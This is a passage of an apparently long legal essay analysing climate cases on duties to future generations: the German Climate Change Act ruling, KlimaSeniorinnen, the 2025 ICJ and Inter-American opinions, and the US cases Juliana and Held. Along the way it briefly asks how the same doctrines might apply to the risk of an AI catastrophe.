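The Federal Constitutional Court used a calculation by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a body of scientific experts, to assess how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit after 2030 under the Act. The council started with the IPCC's estimates of how much the world could still emit. It chose a warming limit of 1.75°C, with a 67% chance of staying below it, and gave Germany 1.1% of the remaining emissions, equal to its share of the world's population. This left Germany with 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) from 2020 onwards.

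The Act's annual limits also covered other greenhouse gases, so the judges first had to work out how much of the permitted total was carbon dioxide.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Germany's carbon budget from 2020 | 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide |
| Greenhouse gases that the Act permitted up to 2030 | about 7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
| Carbon dioxide within that total, at about 88% | a little over 6 gigatonnes |
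| Left for all the years after 2030 | less than 1 gigatonne |

The limits for 2030 alone total 543 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, of which about 480 million would be carbon dioxide. At that rate, the remaining carbon budget would last roughly one more year. Germany would then have to reach neutrality almost immediately, which the complainants called an "emergency stop". The actual situation was slightly worse than these figures suggest, because the Act's limits left out land use and Germany's share of international flights and shipping.

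The council's budget was not especially strict, since a limit of 1.5°C would have produced a smaller one. Dividing the global budget by emissions instead of population could have produced a larger one, because Germany's share of world emissions is well above its share of the population. The court held that Article 20a does not prescribe a method of sharing, but that Germany may not choose one arbitrarily.

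The global figures were uncertain too. The IPCC estimated that, from 2018, the world could emit 420 gigatonnes for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could change these figures by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Uncertainty about past warming could change them by another 250, as could future emissions of other greenhouse gases. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce them by up to 100 more.

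For this reason the judges refused to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact legal limit. In any case, the emissions allowed under the Act would use up most, but not all, of that amount by 2030. The judges therefore found no breach of Article 20a.

The court did find a breach of proportionality, the principle that the state may not burden people's rights more than its purpose justifies. Nobody could say whether the restrictions of the 2030s would be unbearable, but the risk was serious, and the true carbon budget could as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger. The court held that one generation must not use up most of the budget while making few of the cuts, leaving "subsequent generations with a drastic reduction burden".

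Winter thinks this is inconsistent, because the court called the budget too uncertain when it considered health and Article 20a, then relied on it when it considered freedom. The criticism is only partly fair, because judges need a fairly precise number to say that a country has exceeded its budget, but a much less precise one to say that it should prepare for the budget running out.

### What parliament had to change

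Preparing for the end of the budget required early planning. If parliament announces years ahead that transport will have very little left to emit, companies can develop alternatives, cities can build the infrastructure, and people can consider this when choosing a job or a home. They then lose much less freedom when the limit arrives. The court cited Ireland's Supreme Court, which had also required a climate plan to extend far enough into the future.

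The 2019 Act did not ensure such planning. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the government had to produce only one further plan, in 2025. The Act did not specify how many years that plan had to cover or when the next one was due. Even a plan made in 2025 might come too late for people to adjust to limits starting in 2031.

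The Act also left too much to ministers. Because future emission limits affect everyone's freedom, parliament had to set the limits itself or give the government detailed criteria. Parliament's approval of an ordinance was not enough, because a full legislative process lets the opposition and the public debate the decision.

The judges unanimously gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to pass new rules and kept the existing ones in force until then. They did not demand a deeper cut by 2030 or set a figure for later years. Buser (2022) calls the operative part of the decision "rather limited" and attributes this to uncertainty about the carbon budget. The German court had a number from expert advisers, but governments had not endorsed it as they had the 25% cut in the Dutch case.

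### Acting on incomplete evidence

The court also held that when the science is uncertain, Article 20a places a "special duty of care" on parliament. Parliament must consider even mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, as long as they are sufficiently reliable. The judges supported this with the precautionary principle in the UN climate convention.

The IPCC's budget estimates met this standard, although they were uncertain, because many scientists had reviewed them and the IPCC had stated how large the errors might be. The court held that the law had to take the estimates into account, rejecting the federal government's argument that they were too uncertain to draw conclusions from.

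The duty of care prevents a legislature from ignoring reliable warnings, but it does not determine how strongly the legislature must respond. Parliament could consider the IPCC's warning and still pass a law that would use up nearly the whole estimated budget within 11 years, and the court found no breach of the duty. The court also declined to impose a separate duty on parliament to investigate the facts or give reasons.

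### What the state owes to people not yet born

The court found that the state had violated the rights only of people already alive, although its order mentions future generations many times. Intertemporal freedom belongs to anyone in Germany who will still be alive after 2030. It helps the young most because they will live under the later restrictions for longer.

The court based the state's objective duty towards the unborn on both the right to life and Article 20a. Nobody can bring a constitutional complaint on the basis of this duty alone, but under the *Elfes* doctrine of 1957, any law that restricts someone's freedom must comply with the whole constitution. Once the living complainants had shown that the Act affected their own freedom, the judges could therefore check whether it also satisfied Article 20a, including the duty towards the unborn. They found that the state had not breached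 that duty.

The Federal Constitutional Court also said that the constitution contains such a duty because politics follows election cycles and future generations "naturally have no voice of their own". Article 20a is meant to correct this. It could not do so if each parliament decided for itself what the article means, so the judges insisted on their power to review compliance.

As a result, later parliaments may change the climate goal only through an open legislative process that the public can recognise as a change of direction. Weakening the goal also needs a constitutional justification, unless new research shows that warming is less harmful than scientists feared. If research shows that it is more harmful, parliament may have to adopt a stricter goal. Article 20a therefore entrenches the goal to some extent, although an ordinary law still sets the exact temperature.

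### Is the carbon budget a stock of freedom?

Several critics object that the court turned climate protection into a question of freedom. It treats the carbon budget as a stock of freedom to emit, and fairness between generations as a duty on the present one not to take too much of it. This makes climate policy look like the main threat to people's liberty, when climate change itself may threaten it more. Winter points out that the complainants had asked for protection of their health, work and property, and that the court in effect recast this as a request for better protection of their freedom to use energy.

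The objection is strongest for people in the distant future. Someone born in 2120 will need a stable climate but will gain little from a fair division of emissions between the 2020s and the 2040s, because the budget will be gone by then. If two countries emitted the same total and caused the same warming, one with steady cuts and the other with an emergency stop, the freedom argument would count against the emergency stop, even though the choice would make no difference to the person born in 2120.

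In the court's defence, the budget comes from a temperature limit, so the limit protects later generations even if the division of the budget does not. The judges also said that people in the future should not have to practise "radical abstinence" to preserve the natural foundations of life. But a weaker limit protects them less, and the court gave parliament a lot of room to choose the limit. It accepted the Paris goal and a path to 2030 that parliament had probably designed for 2°C.

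Winter notes that the complainants were happy with the ruling because they expected it to lead to larger emissions cuts, which they had wanted from the start.

### The 2021 amendment

The court published its order on 29 April 2021, about five months before a federal election. All the governing parties welcomed it. Within weeks Angela Merkel's government introduced a new bill, which the Bundestag passed before the election.

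| | 2019 Act | After the 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut by 2030, compared with 1990 | at least 55% | at least 65% |
| Cut by 2040 | none set | at least 88% |
| Greenhouse gas neutrality | 2050, as a commitment behind the law | 2045, as a binding target |

The court had required parliament only to plan for the years after 2030, so raising the 2030 target was parliament's own decision. It was sensible, because a smaller remaining burden is easier to spread fairly. Hong writes that the court's calls for legislation have rarely succeeded so quickly. The coming election probably helped, although it is hard to say how much.

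### Later complaints and the 2024 amendment

Other complainants soon tried the same reasoning, but the court declined to take up their cases. One group wanted stricter climate laws from Germany's federal states. The court answered that individual states have no emissions budget of their own, so their laws do not use up anyone's later freedom in the same way. Others wanted a speed limit on motorways. In that decision, according to Hong, the court held that complainants must in principle challenge the total emissions the law permits, not a single measure or the lack of one.

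In January 2026 the court also declined to extend intertemporal freedom to pensions. A student had complained that he was paying into the state pension scheme without the prospect of equivalent benefits later. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026) says the refusal clarifies what intertemporal freedom covers. One difference from the climate case is that a later parliament can reverse pension law but not past carbon dioxide emissions.

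An amendment from Olaf Scholz's coalition, in force since July 2024, loosened the Climate Change Act. The law now puts less weight on whether each sector keeps to its annual limit and more on the country's total emissions. This has some logic, since a tonne emitted by a car does the same damage as a tonne emitted by a power station. But a minister whose sector misses its target is now under less pressure to fix the problem.

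Opponents went back to the Constitutional Court. SFV, a solar energy association, published a complaint that asks the judges to declare parts of the amended Act void. Greenpeace argues that the new system weakens the Act and encourages the government to postpone cuts, the fault the court found in 2021. The court has taken the cases seriously enough to ask the Expertenrat für Klimafragen, the council that monitors the government's climate policy, to comment on four complaints from 2024, according to the council's *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025).

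At least one of the four complaints was still pending in July 2026, when the complainants' law firm, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), filed another brief. In a brief from March, the firm told the court that the government did not dispute the facts but denied having a constitutional responsibility to act, and that the government had weakened or reversed measures since the complaint was filed.

### The government since 2025

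Friedrich Merz's coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats took office in 2025. According to a country report for Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, the coalition plans up to 20 gigawatts of new gas-fired power by 2030, twice as much as its predecessor planned. It also wants to make carbon storage easier by declaring the infrastructure to be of "overriding public interest". By mid-2026 the coalition had not amended the Climate Change Act, so the 2021 targets remained in force while the policies for meeting them changed.

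Administrative courts can enforce some of those targets without deciding any constitutional question. On 29 January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the government had to add measures to its climate programme so that Germany would meet its 2030 target. The claim was based on the Climate Change Act, and the court applied the Act as amended in 2024. A statute like this can give claimants a more precise duty to enforce than the constitution does, but parliament can amend the statute while the case is under way.

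The cabinet adopted a new climate programme on 25 March 2026. The Expertenrat criticised it as insufficient, according to Rechtsanwälte Günther's *Rundschreiben 7*, a newsletter to the people who brought one of the pending complaints.

On 1 October 2026 four young tenants and the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged the government's new buildings law in the Constitutional Court because it allows fossil-fuel heating for decades to come (Kirchner, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, 2026). Complainants from the 2021 case, including the environmental association BUND, followed on 30 November (Rhein-Zeitung, *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, 2026). They are challenging the buildings law as well as laws on carbon storage and on support for gas power plants (Jendrischik, *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*, 2026). BUND argues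 that carbon storage prolongs the use of fossil fuels and that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a rapid end to coal, oil and gas.

The outcome of these cases is hard to predict. When the buildings law was still a bill, the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), considered it an open question how the court would judge the constitutional doubts about it. The complainants can point to the duty to spread the burden fairly and the need to justify any step backwards. But the motorway decision is a serious obstacle, because the complainants are attacking particular laws and the court wants complaints about the total. A government that keeps its climate targets but weakens the measures one at a time is therefore harder to challenge than one that openly lowers the targets.

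## KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland and the 2025 international opinions

The German parliament can amend its Climate Change Act with an ordinary majority, but no parliament can change a treaty that way, because the country owes its obligations to the other countries that signed. If a new majority repealed a climate law that the European Convention on Human Rights requires, the country would be in breach of the Convention, and under the law of treaties it could not use its own legislation as an excuse. A state can leave the Convention with six months' notice, but it remains responsible for what it did before it left. Russia has not been a party since 2022, but the Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026) still describes it as obliged to implement the judgments against it.

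The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Convention imposes a climate duty, but only the European Court of Human Rights can settle what the Convention means for all 46 member states. It did so on 9 April 2024 in a case against Switzerland. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, this was the first time an international court had ruled on human rights grounds that a state was doing too little about climate change.

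The claimants were four older women and an association they belonged to, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (roughly "Swiss senior women for the climate"), which had more than 2,000 members. Older women are especially likely to fall ill or die in heatwaves. In 2016 the group asked the Swiss authorities to do more to cut emissions. The authorities refused to consider the request, and two Swiss courts upheld the refusal. One held that climate change did not affect the women any differently from the general public. The other said they were trying to shape policy in the public interest, which was not what the procedure was for. Neither court examined whether Swiss climate policy was adequate.

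### Why the four women lost and their association won

Only a victim of a violation may complain to the Strasbourg court. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that someone brings for the general public without being personally affected. Climate change affects everyone to some extent, so a loose definition of "victim" would have let almost anybody sue.

The judges therefore set two strict conditions for individuals, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Human Rights and Climate Change* (2024) explains. Climate change must expose the person to significant harm with high intensity, and the person must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures are missing or inadequate. The four women had shown that they suffered during heatwaves, and one had asthma. But the court did not think any of them was in a critical medical condition, and it thought adaptation measures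 could relieve their problems.

The court also repeated its older rule that a future risk can make someone a victim "only in highly exceptional circumstances", as Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024) reports. This rule would be a serious obstacle for anyone complaining in Strasbourg about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

Associations face a different test. They must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there, and their statutes must commit them to defending the human rights of their members or of other affected people. They must also be genuinely qualified to represent people in that country whose lives, health or well-being climate change threatens. The court judges this by factors such as the association's membership, governance and whether it makes a profit. The association does not have to show that any member would qualify as a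 victim.

It is a little strange that an association can bring a claim that none of its members could bring alone. The court reasoned that some people are at a "distinct representational disadvantage" in politics and that an association may be one of the only ways they can be heard. It mentioned the sharing of burdens between generations in this context. But the association still has to represent people who have Convention rights, which the court had limited to people now alive.

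The court also found unanimously that Switzerland had violated Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees access to a court. The Swiss judges had not seriously engaged with the association's claim or addressed whether it had standing.

### What Article 8 requires of a climate policy

By 16 votes to one, the court held that Switzerland had also violated Article 8, on private and family life. It read the article as giving people a right to effective state protection from serious harm that climate change does to their lives, health, well-being and quality of life. It did not rule separately on the right to life, though it said the principles are largely the same.

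The Swiss government had argued that climate policy involves competing interests and that states should have wide discretion over it. The court agreed as far as the choice of measures was concerned. It allowed much less discretion over whether to fight climate change at all and over what goals to set. A state must cut its emissions substantially and progressively, and reach net neutrality within about three decades. To decide whether a state has stayed within its discretion, the court asks whether the authorities have done five things:

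1. They have set a timeline for reaching carbon neutrality and worked out the remaining carbon budget, or used an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions.
2. They have set intermediate targets and pathways for cutting emissions.
3. They can provide evidence that they are meeting the targets.
4. They keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence.
5. They act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner.

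The Court assesses a state's conduct as a whole, so a state that falls short on one point has not necessarily violated the Convention. Switzerland fell short on several points. It had missed earlier emission targets, left gaps in its legislation on interim targets, and not quantified a carbon budget. It objected that there is no established method for calculating a national budget. The judges doubted that a climate framework could be effective without a figure of this kind and noted that the German Constitutional Court had rejected a similar argument.

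These requirements make the case important even though the judges ordered no particular emissions cut. The *Urgenda* order expired at the end of 2020, whereas a duty to set, check and update targets continues under every later government. This duty is also easier to satisfy formally. Article 8 does not prescribe how to divide the global carbon budget between countries, so a state that chooses a method that favours it can have a complete set of targets and still emit far more than its critics consider fair.

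The court held that states must act immediately and set adequate intermediate targets for the years before neutrality, to avoid "a disproportionate burden on future generations". The German judges had reasoned similarly about the years after 2030, but neither ruling gave the unborn rights of their own. Both protected the complainants, their freedom in the German case and their health and well-being in Strasbourg.

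### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the United Kingdom's judge, was the only one to vote against the Article 8 ruling. He agreed that Switzerland had violated Article 6, but argued that the new right to protection from climate change has no basis in Article 8 or anywhere else in the Convention. He also thought the majority had stretched the definition of a victim so far that associations could now bring the public-interest claims the Convention excludes. He warned that governments might spend their time on litigation when they should be negotiating and passing climate laws.

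The objection about victim status seems the strongest, because the majority did not really explain how a group can be more of a victim than the people in it. The answer is mostly practical, since no one could enforce the duty in Strasbourg if neither individuals nor associations could sue.

The majority answered the broader complaint that judges were making policy by saying that courts cannot replace legislatures and governments, but that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law. But the court declined to tell Switzerland what measures to take and ordered it only to pay the association's costs of €80,000.

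### The Portuguese youth case

On the same day, the court dismissed a much more ambitious case, *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and 32 Others*. Six young Portuguese people had sued 33 countries, arguing that emissions from all of them contributed to the heat and fires in Portugal.

The Convention obliges a state to protect the rights of everyone within its "jurisdiction". This usually means the people on its territory, with exceptions such as people on land its army occupies or prisoners its agents hold abroad. The claimants wanted a further exception for climate change, because a state controls the emissions on its territory and those emissions harm people elsewhere. The judges accepted both facts but refused to create the exception. It would have let almost anyone in the world rely on the Convention against any European country, which the court thought would leave states with "an untenable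 level of uncertainty" about their duties.

This ended the claims against the other 32 countries. Portugal had jurisdiction over the six, but they had gone straight to Strasbourg without first suing in the Portuguese courts, so the claim against Portugal failed too. The court rejected a third climate case that day because the claimant, a former French mayor, no longer lived in France.

Together with the Swiss ruling, this means people in Europe can use the Convention to make their own government cut emissions, but not a neighbouring one. Because a handful of countries host the leading AI developers, the same limit applied to AI would leave most people able to sue only a government with little control over the source of the risk.

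### How Switzerland responded

The Swiss parliament reacted first. In June 2024 both chambers adopted declarations criticising the ruling, and the National Council, the lower house, saw no need for Switzerland to do more to comply. International IDEA attributes a description of the judgment as "illegitimate and inappropriate" judicial activism to the government, but its footnote cites the National Council's declaration. The declarations had no legal effect on the judgment, which was final.

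The government, the Federal Council, responded on 28 August 2024 that it remained committed to the Convention but objected to the way the court had applied it to climate change, and it opposed giving associations wider standing. It also considered that Switzerland already met the judgment's requirements on climate policy, citing, among other evidence, a revised law on carbon dioxide. Parliament had passed that law on 15 March 2024, less than four weeks before the ruling, so although it filled some of the gaps the court identified, the judgment did not cause it. Unlike the government, some Swiss critics wanted to leave the Convention altogether, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*.

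#### Supervision by the Committee of Ministers

The Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member governments, checks whether states carry out Strasbourg judgments. Other governments, many with climate problems of their own, therefore decide whether Switzerland has done enough. The Committee can close a case with a final resolution or put pressure on a state with an interim one. It can also vote by a two-thirds majority to send a state back to the court for failing to comply, but it has done this only against Azerbaijan and Turkey, in cases about imprisoned opponents of the government.

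It first reviewed the Swiss case in March 2025. Its decision, the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), recorded that Switzerland had paid the costs on time and that new climate laws had come into force in January. But it asked the government to show that its policy relied on some quantified limit on national emissions.

By September the Committee was largely satisfied on this point. In the Council of Europe's September decision of the same name (2025), it "strongly welcomed" the new legal framework, which aims for net zero by 2050, and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The Committee also stopped examining Swiss measures for adapting to climate change and for informing and consulting the public. It kept the case open to follow how Switzerland implemented its targets and whether Swiss courts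 would now hear cases brought by associations. It invited the government to consider setting up an independent body to monitor climate policy.

UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court's climate change judgment* (2025) reports that three legal scholars, Corina Heri, Charlotte Blattner and Tobias Cadalbert, criticised the Committee for in effect accepting that Switzerland had complied. The criticism has some force. The lack of a carbon budget was one of the main gaps the judgment identified, and letting a state choose any method to fill that gap greatly reduces the pressure on the state. But the court had allowed an "equivalent method" and had not said how strict the budget must be, so the Committee had little basis for demanding more.

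On 30 September 2026 the Federal Council told the Committee that it would not create an independent climate council. The government plans instead to strengthen its existing monitoring. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, see the refusal as part of a pattern of Swiss resistance since the judgment.

The Committee published its latest decision on 4 December 2026. It welcomed an outside expert report that Switzerland had commissioned on how it reviews its climate policy, but asked Switzerland to explain more precisely what steps would make the monitoring effective, according to Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*. It also saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 emissions target under current plans, and asked how the government intended to meet it. The Committee will return to the case by December 2027 (Blick's *Aînées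 pour le climat* (2026)).

The association and Greenpeace Switzerland call the decision another reprimand. Their joint press release, *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (Anliker, 2026), says that this was the third review and that the Committee's answer on Swiss compliance was a clear no. That somewhat overstates the decision, since the Committee had already accepted much of the Swiss framework. But the Committee has refused to close the case while the results are uncertain, so a Swiss government elected after the judgment will still have to report on it.

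### The International Court of Justice on preventing harm

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what international law requires states to do about climate change. Law students in the Pacific had proposed the idea, and the government of Vanuatu, an island country, took it up. The court gave its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025.

They found duties in the climate treaties, human rights law and customary international law. Customary law is the set of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. One is the "no harm" principle, which the Dutch Supreme Court had cited. It requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from significantly harming the environment beyond its borders. The ICJ held that this rule also protects the climate.

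A state cannot leave customary law by giving notice, so in this respect the customary duty is harder for a new government to escape than the Convention is. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but the customary duty still applies to it.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee the result. It must pass suitable rules and enforce them, including against private companies, and it must assess the environmental effects of risky activities in advance. The effort required depends on the danger and on the state's means. Because climate change is so dangerous, the judges described the standard as stringent. They also applied it to the Paris Agreement, and held that each government must aim as high as it can, rather than pledge whatever cuts it likes, so that all the pledges together could limit warming to 1.5°C.

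Two parts of this reasoning do not depend on climate science. The ICJ assessed risk by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a disaster can trigger the duty even if it is fairly unlikely. It also applied the precautionary principle. Both would support an argument that states must guard against an AI catastrophe. But the ICJ was interpreting a rule about environmental harm. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems is a different kind of harm, and the court did not say that the rule covers it.

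The judges described the present generation as a trustee that should pass on decent living conditions, and held that states must take the interests of later generations into account when they carry out their climate duties. But they used fairness between generations to guide how they interpreted existing obligations, and did not derive a separate right or duty from it.

### The Inter-American Court's opinion 32

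The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, went considerably further in advisory opinion 32, published on 3 July 2025. Chile and Colombia had requested the opinion on the climate emergency in January 2023.

The Inter-American Court recognised a separate human right to a healthy climate, derived from the right to a healthy environment. Individually, it protects people whom climate change harms personally. Collectively, it protects nature and humanity as a whole, including future generations. The European Court of Human Rights had refused to give the unborn any rights, so the two courts disagree on this point. The Inter-American Court also required "enhanced" due diligence from states, with binding emission targets that are as ambitious as possible and become stricter over time.

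By four votes to three, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecological balance on which life depends. Such absolute prohibitions, called *jus cogens*, are the strongest rules in international law, and states cannot set them aside even by treaty. The bans on genocide and slavery are the usual examples. But a bare majority of one regional court cannot create a *jus cogens* rule, which needs acceptance by the international community of states as a whole, and the ICJ did not adopt the idea three weeks later.

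### Does a state owe anything to people abroad?

The European and Inter-American courts disagreed before 2025 about when people abroad come within a state's jurisdiction. In Opinion 23 of 2017, the Inter-American Court held that they can if the state controls the activity that harms them and the harm was foreseeable. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar view in 2021, although it dismissed the case before it because the children had not gone to their national courts first. Opinion 32 builds on the 2017 approach. The European Court knew about both precedents when it decided the Portuguese case and chose not to follow them.

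The ICJ did not resolve the dispute, as it said little about when human rights treaties protect people in other countries. But the customary duty to prevent harm inherently covers harm outside a state's own territory. The court added that states owe their main climate duties to all other states, so a state can hold a polluting state responsible even if it has not suffered special damage itself. A state that breaches the duty must stop, and it may have to pay compensation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

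The courts therefore disagree more about who can enforce states' duties beyond their borders than about whether those duties exist. Under customary law, Vanuatu can complain about another country's emissions but its residents cannot. Under the Inter-American approach, they might have a claim as well. The European approach is the most restrictive, but it lets judges predict who will be able to sue whom. It is hardest to defend for dangers that inherently cross borders, because the people with the best claim on a state's caution may have no vote there and no access to its courts.

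### What the opinions can do in court

Both opinions are advisory and non-binding. They answer legal questions, with no defendant and no orders. However, the treaties and customary rules the judges interpreted are binding, and a government that rejects the interpretation has to explain why the court got the law wrong.

How much this helps a claimant depends on the country. The Inter-American Court expects judges in states that have joined the American Convention to take its interpretations into account, including those in advisory opinions. The United States has never ratified that convention. Elsewhere, judges can use the opinions to interpret their own constitutions and statutes but are generally free to disagree.

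In Europe, the opinions can also influence national courts through Strasbourg. In its September 2025 decision on Switzerland, the Committee of Ministers cited the ICJ's opinion as evidence of a growing international consensus. The European Court of Human Rights then drew on both opinions in October 2025 in *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway*, which concerned the Arctic oil licences that Norway's Supreme Court had upheld in 2020. The Court's judgments formally bind only the countries in the case, but national courts elsewhere follow its interpretation of the Convention, as the Hague judges followed the Swiss ruling in the Bonaire case.

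Norway won because it could still assess the climate effects before it allowed any oil production. But the European Court held that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity, it must carry out a timely and comprehensive assessment based on the best available science. For oil, the assessment must include the emissions from burning it, even if buyers burn it abroad.

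## Juliana v United States and Held v Montana: why one youth claim failed and another won

The United States is not covered by the European Convention and never ratified the American Convention, so young Americans who sue over climate change have to rely on federal and state constitutions. Our Children's Trust, a nonprofit law firm in Oregon, has represented them in many of the best-known cases. In *Juliana v United States*, it asked the federal courts to make the government phase out fossil fuels, and lost after almost ten years without a trial. In *Held v Montana*, it persuaded Montana's top court to strike down a state law.

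### The public trust doctrine

Under the public trust doctrine, a government may not dispose of the resources it holds for present and future generations as an ordinary owner could. In the classic American case, the Illinois legislature granted a railway company a large stretch of the lakebed along Chicago's harbour in 1869, and a new legislature repealed the grant four years later. The US Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 1892 because the state held the lakebed in trust and could not permanently give up control of it.

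The public trust doctrine appeals to climate lawyers because it limits what one legislature can do to the next. But a lakebed has boundaries and lies within one state, whereas no government controls the atmosphere. The federal Constitution also doesn't mention a public trust. Ann Aiken, the trial judge in *Juliana*, based one on the Fifth and Ninth Amendments, but the appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether she was right.

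### What the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted

Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in August 2015, alongside an environmental organisation and a plaintiff listed as "Future Generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as its guardian. They complained that the government kept permitting and subsidising fossil fuels although it had long known the danger. They relied on the public trust and on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. American judges have found unwritten rights in this clause, such as the right to marry. The plaintiffs argued that it also contains a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life".

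The Juliana plaintiffs asked the court to declare that the government was violating the Constitution, and to order it to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Judge Aiken was ready to hold a trial, but the government first appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states.

In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit said the government barely disputed the facts. Lyndon Johnson's administration had warned about fossil fuel emissions in 1965, and in 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had projected 2°C of warming by 2040. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the United States came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission to extract them.

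### A court must be able to remedy the harm

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding real disputes, and judges have derived three conditions for standing from it. A plaintiff must have a concrete injury of their own, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court must be able to redress it.

The *Juliana* plaintiffs met the first two conditions well enough to go to trial. One said water scarcity had forced her to leave home and separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Another had repeatedly evacuated his coastal home because of floods. The Ninth Circuit held that it did not matter how many other people climate change had hurt. Since one injured plaintiff is enough, the judges did not have to decide whether "Future Generations" could sue.

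The breadth of the case helped the plaintiffs show causation. In an earlier case, the same court had found the emissions of five oil refineries too small to link to anyone's injuries. Here, the plaintiffs blamed 50 years of federal policy in a country that had produced over 25% of the world's emissions since 1850.

The claim failed the third condition because of the same breadth. In January 2020 the court ruled by two votes to one that it could not give the plaintiffs what they wanted. A declaration might comfort them but would not reduce their injuries. Ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough, because their own experts said the country had to transform its whole energy system. The majority also held that it could not order the plan, because the choices in any effective plan, such as how much to spend on public transport, belong to Congress and the president.

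The plaintiffs replied that the government could choose the policies itself. The Dutch Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in *Urgenda* four weeks earlier. The American judges answered that they would eventually have to decide whether the government's plan was good enough, and then supervise it for decades, without a legal standard to judge it by. The plaintiffs' experts had proposed 350 parts per million as a safe level of carbon dioxide for the whole atmosphere, but a court could not work out from that figure how much the United States had to do. The Dutch judges had a range of emission cuts that governments had repeatedly endorsed for developed countries.

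The majority said it ruled this way reluctantly and that the plaintiffs should take their case to politicians or voters. That advice is little help to children, who cannot vote, and none to people not yet born.

### The asteroid dissent

Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences while an asteroid approaches. She argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to destroy the nation wilfully, and called this the "perpetuity principle". She found support for it in the preamble, which promises the blessings of liberty to "our Posterity", and in Abraham Lincoln's argument that no government provides for its own termination.

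Staton insisted that this was not an environmental right. She argued that courts would only have to stop the government from destroying the country, not find the ideal level of regulation, and that even delaying that destruction would count as a remedy. Judges had supervised school desegregation and prison reform, so she thought they could manage this too.

Staton's principle would presumably also cover a government that knowingly let AI developers risk a national catastrophe. The majority replied that all citizens would feel the end of the republic equally, so no one would have the individual injury needed for standing. It also objected that Staton had offered no way to measure how much warming would amount to destroying the country. Under this reasoning, the owner of a flooded house has standing to sue over that damage but not over a threat to everyone's survival. A plaintiff suing in federal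 court over the risk of an AI catastrophe that has not yet hurt anybody and might kill everybody at once would therefore have close to the weakest possible case.

Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit's Juliana Decision*, took some comfort that the majority had not called climate change a "political question", a ruling that would have closed the courts in the western states to constitutional climate claims. The plaintiffs then narrowed their request to a declaration, but the appeals court ordered Judge Aiken to dismiss the case in 2024. The Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025 by declining to hear the plaintiffs' appeal (Environmental Health News, *Youth climate lawsuits persist in U.S. courts despite Supreme Court rejection*).

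### Montana's constitution and the law that *Held* challenged

Montana's 1972 constitution lists "the right to a clean and healthful environment" among every person's inalienable rights. Another article obliges the state and each person to "maintain and improve" such an environment "for present and future generations", and requires lawmakers to create effective legal remedies against damage to the "environmental life support system". According to the Montana Supreme Court's *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), the delegates who wrote the constitution wanted the strongest environmental section of any state, and they added the individual right by 79 votes to 7.

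Sixteen people aged 2 to 18 sued Montana in March 2020. They first asked for much the same remedies as the *Juliana* plaintiffs, including a plan to cut emissions, an expert to review it and continuing court supervision. The trial court dismissed these requests as beyond its authority, leaving challenges to particular state laws. The legislature repealed one of these laws, an energy policy that promoted fossil fuels, three months before the trial.

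The plaintiffs in Held also challenged a provision of the Montana Environmental Policy Act. The Act makes state agencies study the environmental effects of a project, such as a coal mine, before they permit it. From 2011 the provision barred agencies from considering effects beyond Montana's borders, and they stopped analysing greenhouse gases. In April 2023 a judge in a separate case held that they still had to consider the effects of those gases within the state. Within weeks the legislature forbade agencies, with narrow exceptions, to evaluate greenhouse gas emissions or their effects on the climate anywhere.

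### The 2023 trial

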